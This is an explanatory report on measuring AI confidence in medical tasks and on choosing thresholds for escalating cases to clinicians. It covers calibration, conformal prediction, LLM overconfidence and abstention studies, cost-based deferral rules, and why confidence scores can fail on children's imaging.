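The softmax probability takes no extra computation, because the model already produces it. Its main weakness is that the probabilities always add up to 100% across the labels on the model's list. If a child has a disease that isn't on the list, the wrong labels still get all the probability, and one of them may get most of it.

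A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for free text, because multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of that exact wording. "Right-sided pneumonia" and "pneumonia on the right" would therefore split the probability of a single diagnosis between them.

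Developers can also train several models for the same task, each from a different random starting point or a different resampling of the data. They run this ensemble on the case, average the probabilities and measure how much the models' outputs differ, as Kompa and colleagues did with their 1,000 heart-disease models. If five models give a finding probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90, the average is 0.90. If they give it 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.57, the average is still 0.90, but one model is far from the rest, which is a reason to check the case. Running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one, and they can all make the same mistake if they were trained on data from the same patients.

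### Asking the model, once or many times

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's confidence is to ask it for a rating. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, told each model to choose an answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works on any chatbot, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities. But the rating is itself generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

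Another option is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. The answers can differ because language models normally pick their tokens partly at random. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) used 20 answers per question. If 14 of the 20 mean pneumonia, 4 mean heart failure and 2 mean a blood clot in the lung, the model's answer is pneumonia and its confidence is 14/20, or 0.70.

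Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, summarizes the whole spread of answers. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that 14 phrasings of pneumonia count as one answer, and then applies the standard entropy formula to the groups:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

The entropy is 0 if all 20 answers mean the same thing and about 3.0 if all 20 differ in meaning, so high entropy corresponds to low confidence.

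A model that makes the same mistake every time will also score 0. Systems that combine answers by consensus have a similar problem, and *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) presents ProbeGuard, a method for making such systems abstain on medical questions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to language models on medical exam questions, with a target of 90%. One version works like this:

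1. Set aside some cases with known answers. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions.
2. For each of these cases, subtract the probability the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. Find the value that 90% of the results do not exceed (with a small correction for the number of cases). Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose own result is 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

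The X-ray above would get the list "pneumonia, fluid". An X-ray with a 0.95 probability of being normal would get only one label, "normal". A system could act on cases with one label and escalate the rest.

The method guarantees that the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because a worse model produces longer lists. But new cases have to resemble those set aside in step 1, and the 90% is an average over all lists. Suppose that 60 of 100 cases get one-label lists and 40 get longer ones. If all 40 longer lists contain the right answer, the system can be wrong on 10 of the 60 one-label cases and still meet its target. Its accuracy would then be only 83% on the one-label cases, which no clinician sees.

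### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
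|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 |

Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

That average doesn't show that the whole gap comes from the high-confidence cases, which a system would handle without a human. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If all 100 cases at 0.9 had been correct, the ECE would be the same, but the model would be underconfident, and the result would be unnecessary escalations instead of missed errors.

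### Why calibration is not enough

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for choosing which cases to escalate. If a model gives every case a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but a threshold of 0.75 escalates nothing and a threshold of 0.85 escalates everything. Clinicians with time to review 200 of 1,000 cases would have to pick at random, and they would find about 40 of the 200 errors.

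This model lacks ranking quality, which means giving wrong outputs lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is calculated like the AUC in the chest X-ray studies, but it compares right outputs with wrong ones instead of abnormal films with normal ones. The model that always gives 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

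The 200 cases in the table include 140 right outputs and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong output. The right output has higher confidence in 3,200 pairs and ties in 4,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) ÷ 8,400, or 0.62. An ECE of 0.05 is low for a medical language model, but the confidence scores rank right outputs above wrong ones only a little better than chance.

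### Overconfidence in language models

Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine language models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, although their accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model assigned to its answer token was a better predictor for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

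For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, the study's figures imply that the best threshold on token probability would send about 28% of questions to a human and catch 87% of the wrong answers. The best threshold on stated confidence would send more questions (38%) and catch fewer of the wrong answers (74%). Both results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for testing.

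Other studies also found stated confidence to be a weak signal:

- *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence* covers 48 models and 300 gastroenterology questions. Even the best-calibrated models had an AUROC of about 0.6.
- *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 67 of its 71 wrong answers. Only five of its 237 answers got a lower rating. Four of those five were wrong, so a low rating was informative but very rare.
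- In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), which tested models on questions about radiology reports, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.124. Grok gave itself 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers.

Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues found that confidence was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in more accurate models, so it may predict error better in current models than these figures suggest.

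Token probability looks like the better choice, but it isn't always available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their makers did not provide token probabilities at the time, and Machcha and colleagues could not apply conformal prediction to OpenAI's reasoning models for the same reason. Token probability is also harder to apply to a reply to a parent, which, unlike a single-letter exam answer, has no single token that stands for the diagnosis.

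### Overconfidence in models that read images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. Byun and colleagues tested eight openly available ones on questions about medical images and measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers. Every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. The largest Qwen3-VL model was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, and a version a quarter of its size was right 61% of the time with an average confidence of 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently improve calibration either.

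Platt scaling, a simple correction, uses cases with known answers to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into a more accurate number. In the mid-sized models, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with a fixed set of answers, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended ones.

The correction left AUROC unchanged because it raises or lowers the confidence scores without changing their order. The mid-sized Qwen3-VL had an AUROC of 0.55 on fixed-answer questions before and after the correction. Its corrected confidence would be about right on average, but a hospital could barely use it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

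Improving the ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether an answer depends on the image, since a model can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. This raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the eight models, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions.

A calibration method that works on one set of images may not work on another. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven methods on eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, then ranked them again on similar images from other sources. The two rankings were negatively correlated in 17 of the 30 comparisons, and none of the 30 showed a statistically significant positive correlation. So a hospital can't assume that the method a vendor found best will be best on its own images. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability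 of language models' uncertainty scores also depends on the medical specialty and the type of question. Differences between patient groups, such as children and adults, are another reason to check calibration locally.

### Whether models abstain when they should

A separate confidence score would be unnecessary if language models abstained whenever they were likely to be wrong. Researchers usually test whether they do by removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question and adding an option to abstain. Every remaining diagnosis is wrong, so the model should always abstain.

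In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used this design and presented abstention to the models as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

How often a model abstains depends heavily on how the option to abstain is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three question sets, one of which used difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. When the right answer was removed from these cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases when that was offered instead, and "I need assistance" in 20%. "I need assistance" is the closest of the three to handing the case to a human, and on average the 17 models used it least. Larger models were better at finding the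 right answer when it was there, but their abstention improved less.

More recent models still have this problem. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that the best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 54% of the unanswerable questions in a difficult medical set with images. It answered between 17% and 38% of them in five sets that were not specifically medical.

Machcha and colleagues also deleted a key clinical detail from each question while leaving the right answer among the options. Human annotators then judged whether abstaining was appropriate. When the model abstained, it was right to do so 71% of the time, but it abstained on only 5 of the 38 questions where it should have (13%). The sample is small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the model clearly failed to abstain on most of these questions.

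In that study, adding an abstain option generally lengthened the conformal lists more than deleting the key detail did, which suggests that models respond more to a question's format than to its content. Part of the added length may come from the abstain option itself joining the list. The evidence on whether reasoning increases abstention is mixed. Machcha and colleagues found that Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on, while Guo and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised abstention by 2 to 9 percentage points on average.

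These tests are a limited guide to when a model should escalate a case. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that most of them assume a model should abstain whenever information is missing. Sometimes the missing information wouldn't change the decision, such as when a patient's known conditions already put a risk score above the treatment threshold. Deleting the right answer from a question shows what a model does when every option is wrong, but not whether it abstains on ordinary questions it would get wrong.

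*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that even a model that abstains often might not abstain on the cases it would get wrong. In that study, physicians and language models graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained.

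For now, developers will probably get better results by computing a confidence score and applying a threshold outside the model than by relying on the model to choose "I don't know". GPT-4o's token probabilities identified most of its wrong exam answers, even though its stated confidence was nearly always high.

### OmniMed-Jev

Tang and Chen (2026) argue in *OmniMed-Jev* that much of the problem comes from making models answer in text. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, but a clinician needs the probability of a diagnosis. Tang and Chen adapted MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google, to give a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. The idea comes from Jev, a general-purpose decision model from TypeSafe AI.

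The model receives an image, a question and the options as text, with a special marker after each option. A small added network converts the model's internal state at each marker into a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct option. The options can be diagnoses, yes or no for a single finding, or values on a scale, such as a cell count. The model can answer 14 yes/no questions about a chest X-ray in one pass.

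For comparison, Tang and Chen trained the same MedGemma model on the same 23,558 cases to write its answers as text, then reconstructed its confidence from the token probabilities of each option. They tested both versions on the same 726 cases. The table gives the text version's result first and OmniMed-Jev's second.

| Task | ECE | Error rate | Average error, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|
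| Classifying images | 0.26 → 0.08 | 45% → 36% | 20% → 14% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.30 → 0.01 | 48% → 6% | 25% → 1% |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 → 0.04 | 100% → 68% | 100% → 39% |
| Measurements | 0.13 → 0.09 | 54% → 52% | 23% → 23% |

The last column measures selective prediction. It is the average of the error rates calculated as answers are added in order from most to least confident. If confidence were unrelated to error, this average would be about the same as the error rate over all answers.

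Calibration improved on all four tasks, but ranking improved much less on two of them. For image classification, ordering by confidence reduced the average error to 45% of the ordinary error rate in the text version and 38% in OmniMed-Jev. For measurements, the two versions were nearly equal.

The results for chest X-rays and counting reflect the reconstruction more than the text model. The reconstructed yes/no answers about chest X-rays were wrong almost half the time, but the text model's written answers were about as good as OmniMed-Jev's. The reconstruction never gave the highest probability to the correct cell count, although the text model wrote the correct count for 13% of the images. On average, the text model's written counts were closer to the true count than OmniMed-Jev's.

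Two other features of the comparison favor OmniMed-Jev. It learned from 155,729 decisions, because each finding on an X-ray counted as one, while the text model learned from one answer per case. Tang and Chen also didn't apply Platt scaling to the text model, although in Byun and colleagues' study it reduced calibration error by a similar amount with much less computation. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the results don't show whether OmniMed-Jev stays calibrated at a new hospital.

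When Tang and Chen added "none" to every list of options, OmniMed-Jev gave that option an average probability of 0.40 on decisions it got right and 0.17 on those it got wrong. A system that treated "none" as a request for help would have mostly escalated cases the model had got right. Tang and Chen report this result as unexplained. One possibility is that "none" overlaps in meaning with "no", which is the correct answer to most questions about individual X-ray findings.

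### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

A low confidence score doesn't show whether the uncertainty is epistemic (missing data) or aleatoric (an ambiguous case). The most common way to separate the two is to use an ensemble of models and measure uncertainty as entropy. For a yes/no question, entropy runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (evenly split).

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability.
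- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the models' individual entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose four models estimate the probability of a fracture on two X-rays:

| X-ray | Four models' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The average probability is 0.5 for both X-rays. Every model gives a probability near 0.5 for X-ray A, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. For X-ray B, some models give a probability near 0 and others near 1, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to read such an image.

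A language model's answers to the same question can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. One way to tell which is to write several clarified versions of the question, for example with different durations of fever, and ask each version several times. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the original question was ambiguous. If they still differ within each version, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

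The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can easily be wrong. Four models trained only on adults might all give a 99% probability that a baby's thymus is diseased lung. Both kinds of uncertainty would then be close to zero, even though the answer is wrong. Or all four might give probabilities near 0.5 because their training data included no babies' chests. The formula would count that uncertainty as aleatoric, although training on images of babies would fix it.

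The most reliable check is to add relevant data and see whether the errors go away, as they largely did when researchers adapted the lung-outlining model to children's chests. Developers can also check whether aleatoric uncertainty is highest on cases where experts disagree. A deployed system can't retrain itself for each patient, so it has to rely on its uncertainty estimate.

The studies of medical language and vision-language models above did not test how accurately anyone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Hospitals should therefore be cautious about using the distinction to decide what a clinician sees, for example by hiding a recommendation when the uncertainty appears to be epistemic. Total uncertainty is a safer trigger for escalation, because either kind may mean that a case needs a human.

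## Where to set the threshold for escalation

A confidence score can trigger escalation only after someone chooses a threshold. The standard way to choose it is to compare the expected loss from acting on an output with the expected loss from having a human check it.

### The cost rule

The rule that a model should abstain when its confidence is below 1 − α, where α is the penalty for abstaining, is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It ignores what happens to the case afterwards. In medicine, a clinician takes over the case and may also get it wrong. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a version that allows for this: hand over a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. For a medical output, the rule needs four numbers:

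- *p*, the calibrated chance that the output is right
- *L*, the harm done by an error that nobody catches
- *c*, the cost of a review, including the clinician's time and any delay
- *h*, the reviewer's own error rate on such cases

Acting on the output has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Escalating it costs *c* + *h* × *L*, because the reviewer's errors do harm too. Escalation is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

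1 − *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*

The threshold is therefore 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*. Only the ratio of review cost to harm matters, so they can be in any unit as long as both use the same one.

If *L* = 100, *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. At 90% confidence, the expected loss is 10 from acting and 7 from escalating, so the system sends the case to the reviewer. At 95% confidence, the expected loss from acting falls to 5, so the system acts.

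Doubling the harm to 200 raises the threshold only to 0.94. The threshold can't pass 0.95 however large the harm, because a reviewer who errs on 5% of cases can't improve on an output that is 95% likely to be right. If the harm stays at 200 but the reviewer is a generalist who errs on 15% of children's cases, the threshold falls to 0.84.

The reviewer's skill can therefore matter more than the stakes. This weakens one argument for sending more children's cases to a human, which is that errors harm children more. When the review cost is already small compared with the harm, greater harm barely changes the threshold. It has more effect when the review cost is relatively high. With a review cost of 2 and a 5% reviewer error rate, raising the harm from 10 to 20 moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85.

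A threshold of 0.84 means that the generalist reviewer adds little to the children's cases, not that those cases are safe to automate. A better reviewer may be worth paying for. Sending a case to the generalist costs 2 + 0.15 × 200 = 32, while sending it to a pediatric specialist who errs on 5% of cases and charges three times as much costs 6 + 0.05 × 200 = 16. The hospital could pay the specialist up to 22 per case before the generalist became the better choice.

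All of this assumes that *p* is calibrated, which may not hold for children if the model was trained on data from adults. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each output class. The rule also assumes that every error does the same harm, and that *h* is estimated from the kind of cases the system escalates.

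### How often reviewers err on children's cases

An error rate of 15% is realistic for a generalist. For *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?* (Klein, Offiah and colleagues, 2025), seven pediatric radiologists in different European countries rechecked 464 imaging reports written outside office hours.

| Who wrote the report | Reports | Disputed | Disputed, with direct clinical consequences |
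|---|---|---|---|
| General radiologist | 123 | 36.6% | 23.6% |
| Resident (radiologist in training) | 282 | 17.4% | 8.9% |
| Pediatric radiologist | 59 | 0% | 0% |

With *h* taken from the last column, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, the threshold would be 0.74 for a general radiologist and 0.89 for a resident. These figures are rough, partly because the three groups may have read different kinds of cases. The pediatric radiologists who checked the reports could also see who had written each one, so the zero probably understates their colleagues' errors.

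The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) compared emergency physicians' readings of 16,111 X-rays with those of the radiologists who read them the next morning. The two agreed on 94.1% of adults' X-rays but only 70.8% of those of children aged 6 and under. Across all ages, however, three quarters of the disagreements needed no further action. A hospital that used the 29% disagreement rate for young children as *h*, but counted only the model's serious mistakes, would set its threshold far too low.

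The type of scan also matters. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers studies in which a second radiologist rechecked the first one's work. It reports frequent discrepancies in children's brain and body scans and far fewer in X-rays of their arms and legs, so a single value of *h* for "pediatric imaging" would be wrong for both.

Escalated cases are also harder than average, for people as well as for models. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that detects signs of a severe form of lung failure on 414 chest X-rays of adults. Physicians were right on 80.8% of readings overall, but on only 69.8% for the fifth of X-rays where the model was uncertain. The model was right on 59.6% of those, so escalating 100 of them would add about 10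 correct readings, compared with the 21 that the physicians' overall accuracy would suggest.

### Missed disease and false alarms

When all errors count equally, the rule requires the same confidence for "disease" as for "normal". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes Chow's rule for two classes as a middle band of probabilities in which the machine abstains. In the first example above, the band runs from a 7% to a 93% probability of disease.

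Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let *M* be the harm of a miss, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *q* the calibrated probability of disease. The system then has three options:

- Report "normal", at an expected cost of *q* × *M*
- Report "disease", at an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*
- Escalate, at an expected cost of *c* + *h* × (*q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × *F*), if the reviewer errs equally often on sick and healthy patients

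It should take the cheapest. The table shows the result for *M* = 100, *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.05.

| Harm of a false alarm | Report "normal" without review if the probability of disease is below | Report "disease" without review if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 93% |
| 50 | 5% | 87% |
| 10 | 3% | 52% |

In the bottom row, the system needs 97% confidence to clear a patient but only 52% to report disease. These thresholds might suit a suspected wrist fracture, where a false alarm means a splint and a second look. They would be a poor fit for a child's thyroid nodule, because a false alarm can lead to a needle biopsy or an operation, so the middle row is probably a better choice there.

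*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the costs of errors are usually unknown in practice. A hospital that can't estimate the cost of a missed fracture can still check how many errors each possible threshold lets through.

### The curve of error against automated share

To draw this curve, the hospital needs test cases with known answers. It sorts them by confidence and works out, for each possible threshold, what share of cases the system would handle alone and how many of those it would get wrong. Tang and Chen report averages for selective prediction, each of which summarizes such a curve in one number.

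*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) gives unusually clear figures. The model reads reports of clinical trials rather than treating patients, and decides whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The last column applies the error rates to the 1,218 test questions.

| Automated share | Error rate among automated answers | Errors that get through |
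|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3% | 89 |
| 80% | 2.6% | 25 |
| 35% | 0% | 0 |

Escalating the least confident 20% means checking 244 answers and finding 64 errors, about one error for every four answers checked. Finding the remaining 25 errors would take another 548 checks, or about 22 per error.

Chow proved, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates, that the slope of the curve at any point equals the chance of error at the threshold. At a threshold of 0.93, the model has a 7% chance of being wrong on the next case to escalate. Sending 100 such cases to a reviewer removes about seven of the model's errors and adds about five of the reviewer's. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, avoiding a net two errors is worth 200 and the reviews cost 200, so escalating more cases gains nothing.

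The curve doesn't count the reviewer's errors, so it can make escalation look better than it is. If a reviewer errs on 5% of Li's 244 escalated questions, that adds 12 errors to the 25 that escalation misses, for a total of 37. At a 30% error rate, the total is 98, which is worse than the 89 errors with no escalation.

Li encountered this problem when using another model as the reviewer. Passing an earlier version's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger general-purpose model that was less accurate on this task, lowered estimated accuracy at every share tested. The released model therefore answers every question itself.

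### When reviewers run short of time

A threshold also determines how much work reviewers get. If it sends 120 cases a day to a radiologist who can read 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after five days a new case waits a full day.

Delays begin well before reviewers reach full capacity because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time to a finished review, in hours, is 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − cases arriving per hour). For a radiologist who can read ten cases an hour, that is half an hour when eight arrive, one hour when nine arrive and two hours when 9.5 arrive. A slightly higher threshold can therefore double the wait. The timing of capacity also matters, because spare time during a quiet week doesn't shorten the wait on a busy night. For this reason, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*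 (2024) limits the number of cases each reviewer can take in a set period, such as a day.

Many earlier designs gave every review the same cost, but *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) lets the cost depend on the delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best threshold under such conditions. It assumes that experts never err, so the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*, but the review cost *c* now includes the extra waiting that one more case imposes on later ones, so the threshold depends on the backlog. If reviewers instead err 5% of the time and *L* = 100, a review cost of 2 at a quiet time gives the usual threshold of 0.93, and a backlog that raises the cost to 10 lowers the threshold to 0.85. A child's X-ray read with 90% confidence would then go to a radiologist at the quiet time but not during the backlog. This minimizes the average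 cost, but parents might reasonably object, and a hospital could call in a second radiologist instead.

Saketos and colleagues also address missing feedback. Their system learns how often each level of confidence is right, but it gets feedback only on the cases it escalates, after they are reviewed. A few lucky early results could make 80% confidence look safe. The system would then stop escalating those cases, so no reviews would reveal the mistake. To prevent this, it assumes a pessimistic accuracy for each confidence level until enough reviews have come in. Having radiologists re-read a random sample of automated cases, as Nash and colleagues suggest for normal chest X-rays, would also help.

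Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If longer queues also tire reviewers, a high threshold could raise both *h* and the delay.

### Putting a larger model before the human

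Trying a stronger model before handing a case to a human can save clinicians' time. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a chain of a small language model, a larger one and a human. The main experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, both tiny by current standards, on two sets of medical exam questions and two of school science questions. They corrected the models' confidence using 100 questions with known answers.

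The first experiment measured how much accuracy the two-model chain gained per unit of computing, compared with using the larger model for everything. On the easier science set, the best method's gain per unit was 118% higher. On the two medical sets, the best gains were 6% and 3% higher, with standard errors of about 10 and 9 percentage points, so there was no clear benefit. Sending medical questions to the larger model based on confidence did about as well as sending the same number at random.

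The second experiment added the human and adjusted the thresholds as answers came in. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an escalation, plus a small amount for computing. Over 1,000 questions, the chain had a lower total penalty than either model alone on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. On MedQA, a set of US medical board exam questions, the advantage was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

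The human in this experiment was simulated and always right, so *h* was zero and the results are weak evidence about real clinicians. The chain also did not use the cost rule to decide when to ask for human review. It called the human when its confidence estimate was unstable, so a question with a steady confidence of 40% could still get an automatic answer. The medical results were weak mostly because the confidence score often failed to rank wrong answers below right ones, which no threshold can fix.

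### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses an average error rate for the reviewer, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. A method called learning to defer trains the escalation rule on the reviewer's errors as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag set out an influential version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

Each training example consists of a case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The model computes a score for every possible answer and one more for "defer". Training always raises the score of the right answer, and raises the "defer" score only when the expert was right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest score. Mou and colleagues explain that, ideally, the system would defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case.

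Suppose a model reads two X-rays with 80% confidence, one of a 12-year-old's wrist and one of a newborn's chest. The general radiologist on duty would read the wrist correctly 95% of the time and the chest 70% of the time. A confidence threshold of 84% would send both X-rays to the radiologist, but a well-trained deferral rule would send only the wrist, because it also accounts for the radiologist's accuracy. The newborn's X-ray should go to a pediatric radiologist if the system can choose one.

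The model's confidence alone is enough to decide when to escalate if the reviewer is about equally accurate on all cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that, for two models in a chain, the best rule for passing a case to the second model depends on the difference between their chances of being right. Soen and colleagues note that confidence rules can fail when the experts are specialized or when the cases differ from the training data. Both conditions are likely when a hospital uses an adult-trained model on children.

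A learned rule can benefit even from a weaker second reader. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small language model classified clinical text and could pass cases to a larger model that was less accurate overall on one of the two datasets. The system sent the larger model only the 7% of cases where the small model was likely to be wrong and the larger one likely to be right. The larger model was right on 89% of these, compared with 83% of all cases. In Li's experiment, where cases were passed on by confidence alone, a weaker second reader brought no benefit.

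The main obstacle is data. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) lists the need for both human predictions and true answers as one of two main difficulties in training such systems. Hospital records often don't contain both. If the only "right answer" on file is the radiologist's own report, the radiologist will appear never to err. Reviewers also change. Mou and colleagues improved results by giving the rule a record of the expert's recent correct and incorrect answers, but they tested this on simulated experts.

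Data on young children are especially scarce. At the hospital that Tranovich and colleagues studied, patients aged 6 and under accounted for 1.5% of the X-rays, or about 240 in three years. Emergency physicians and radiologists disagreed on roughly 70 of them, mostly over hazy patches in the lungs. A rule trained on all 16,111 X-rays would mainly reflect how well the emergency physicians read adults' X-rays. It could then send toddlers' chest X-rays to emergency physicians based on a 94% agreement rate that doesn't apply to toddlers.

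## Why confidence scores can fail for children

The cost rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A hospital that checks calibration on all its patients together is mostly checking it on adults, and the model's scores could still be far too high for children.

### Confidence measures distance from a boundary

A classifier learns a boundary between its labels, and its confidence grows with a case's distance from that boundary. The confidence score doesn't measure whether the training data included similar patients.

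Take a simplified model that detects enlarged hearts from one number, the width of the heart as a percentage of the width of the chest. After training on adults, it puts the boundary at 50% and computes:

probability of an enlarged heart = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ratio − 50) ÷ 2))

An adult with a ratio of 51% gets a probability of 0.62, so a confidence rule sends the case to a radiologist. A newborn with a ratio of 58% gets 0.98, so the system acts on the output without review, even though the newborn's heart is normal because the limit at that age is 60%. The newborn's probability is high because the formula counts a ratio that would be very unusual in a healthy adult as strong evidence of disease.

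Image models use thousands of learned features instead of one, but they can fail in the same way. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, a paper on networks that detect eye disease, explains that which images a classifier is uncertain about depends on the task it learned, so it can confidently label an image that is far from all its training data. In an extreme case, *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) ran a common chest X-ray classifier on other kinds of image, including X-rays of other body parts. The classifier's outputs distinguished these from real chest X-rays no better than chance.

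Training several models and checking whether they agree may not catch errors in children's cases. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes classifiers for enlarged hearts, trained on four different adult datasets. The classifiers raised more false alarms in younger healthy children than in older ones, up to age 11, regardless of which dataset they were trained on. The models in such an ensemble would often agree on the wrong answer, and the ensemble would report high confidence.

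A child's case can also fall near the decision boundary and get a low score, and then the confidence rule works as intended. Which happens more often has to be measured for each tool.

### How averages hide errors on children

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage (the share of lists that contain the right answer) only on average. Suppose a hospital aims for 90% coverage, and 5% of its patients are children:

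| | Patients | Lists containing the right answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Children | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The method meets its target even though almost half the children's lists are wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a similar example for skin images, with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for Black patients.

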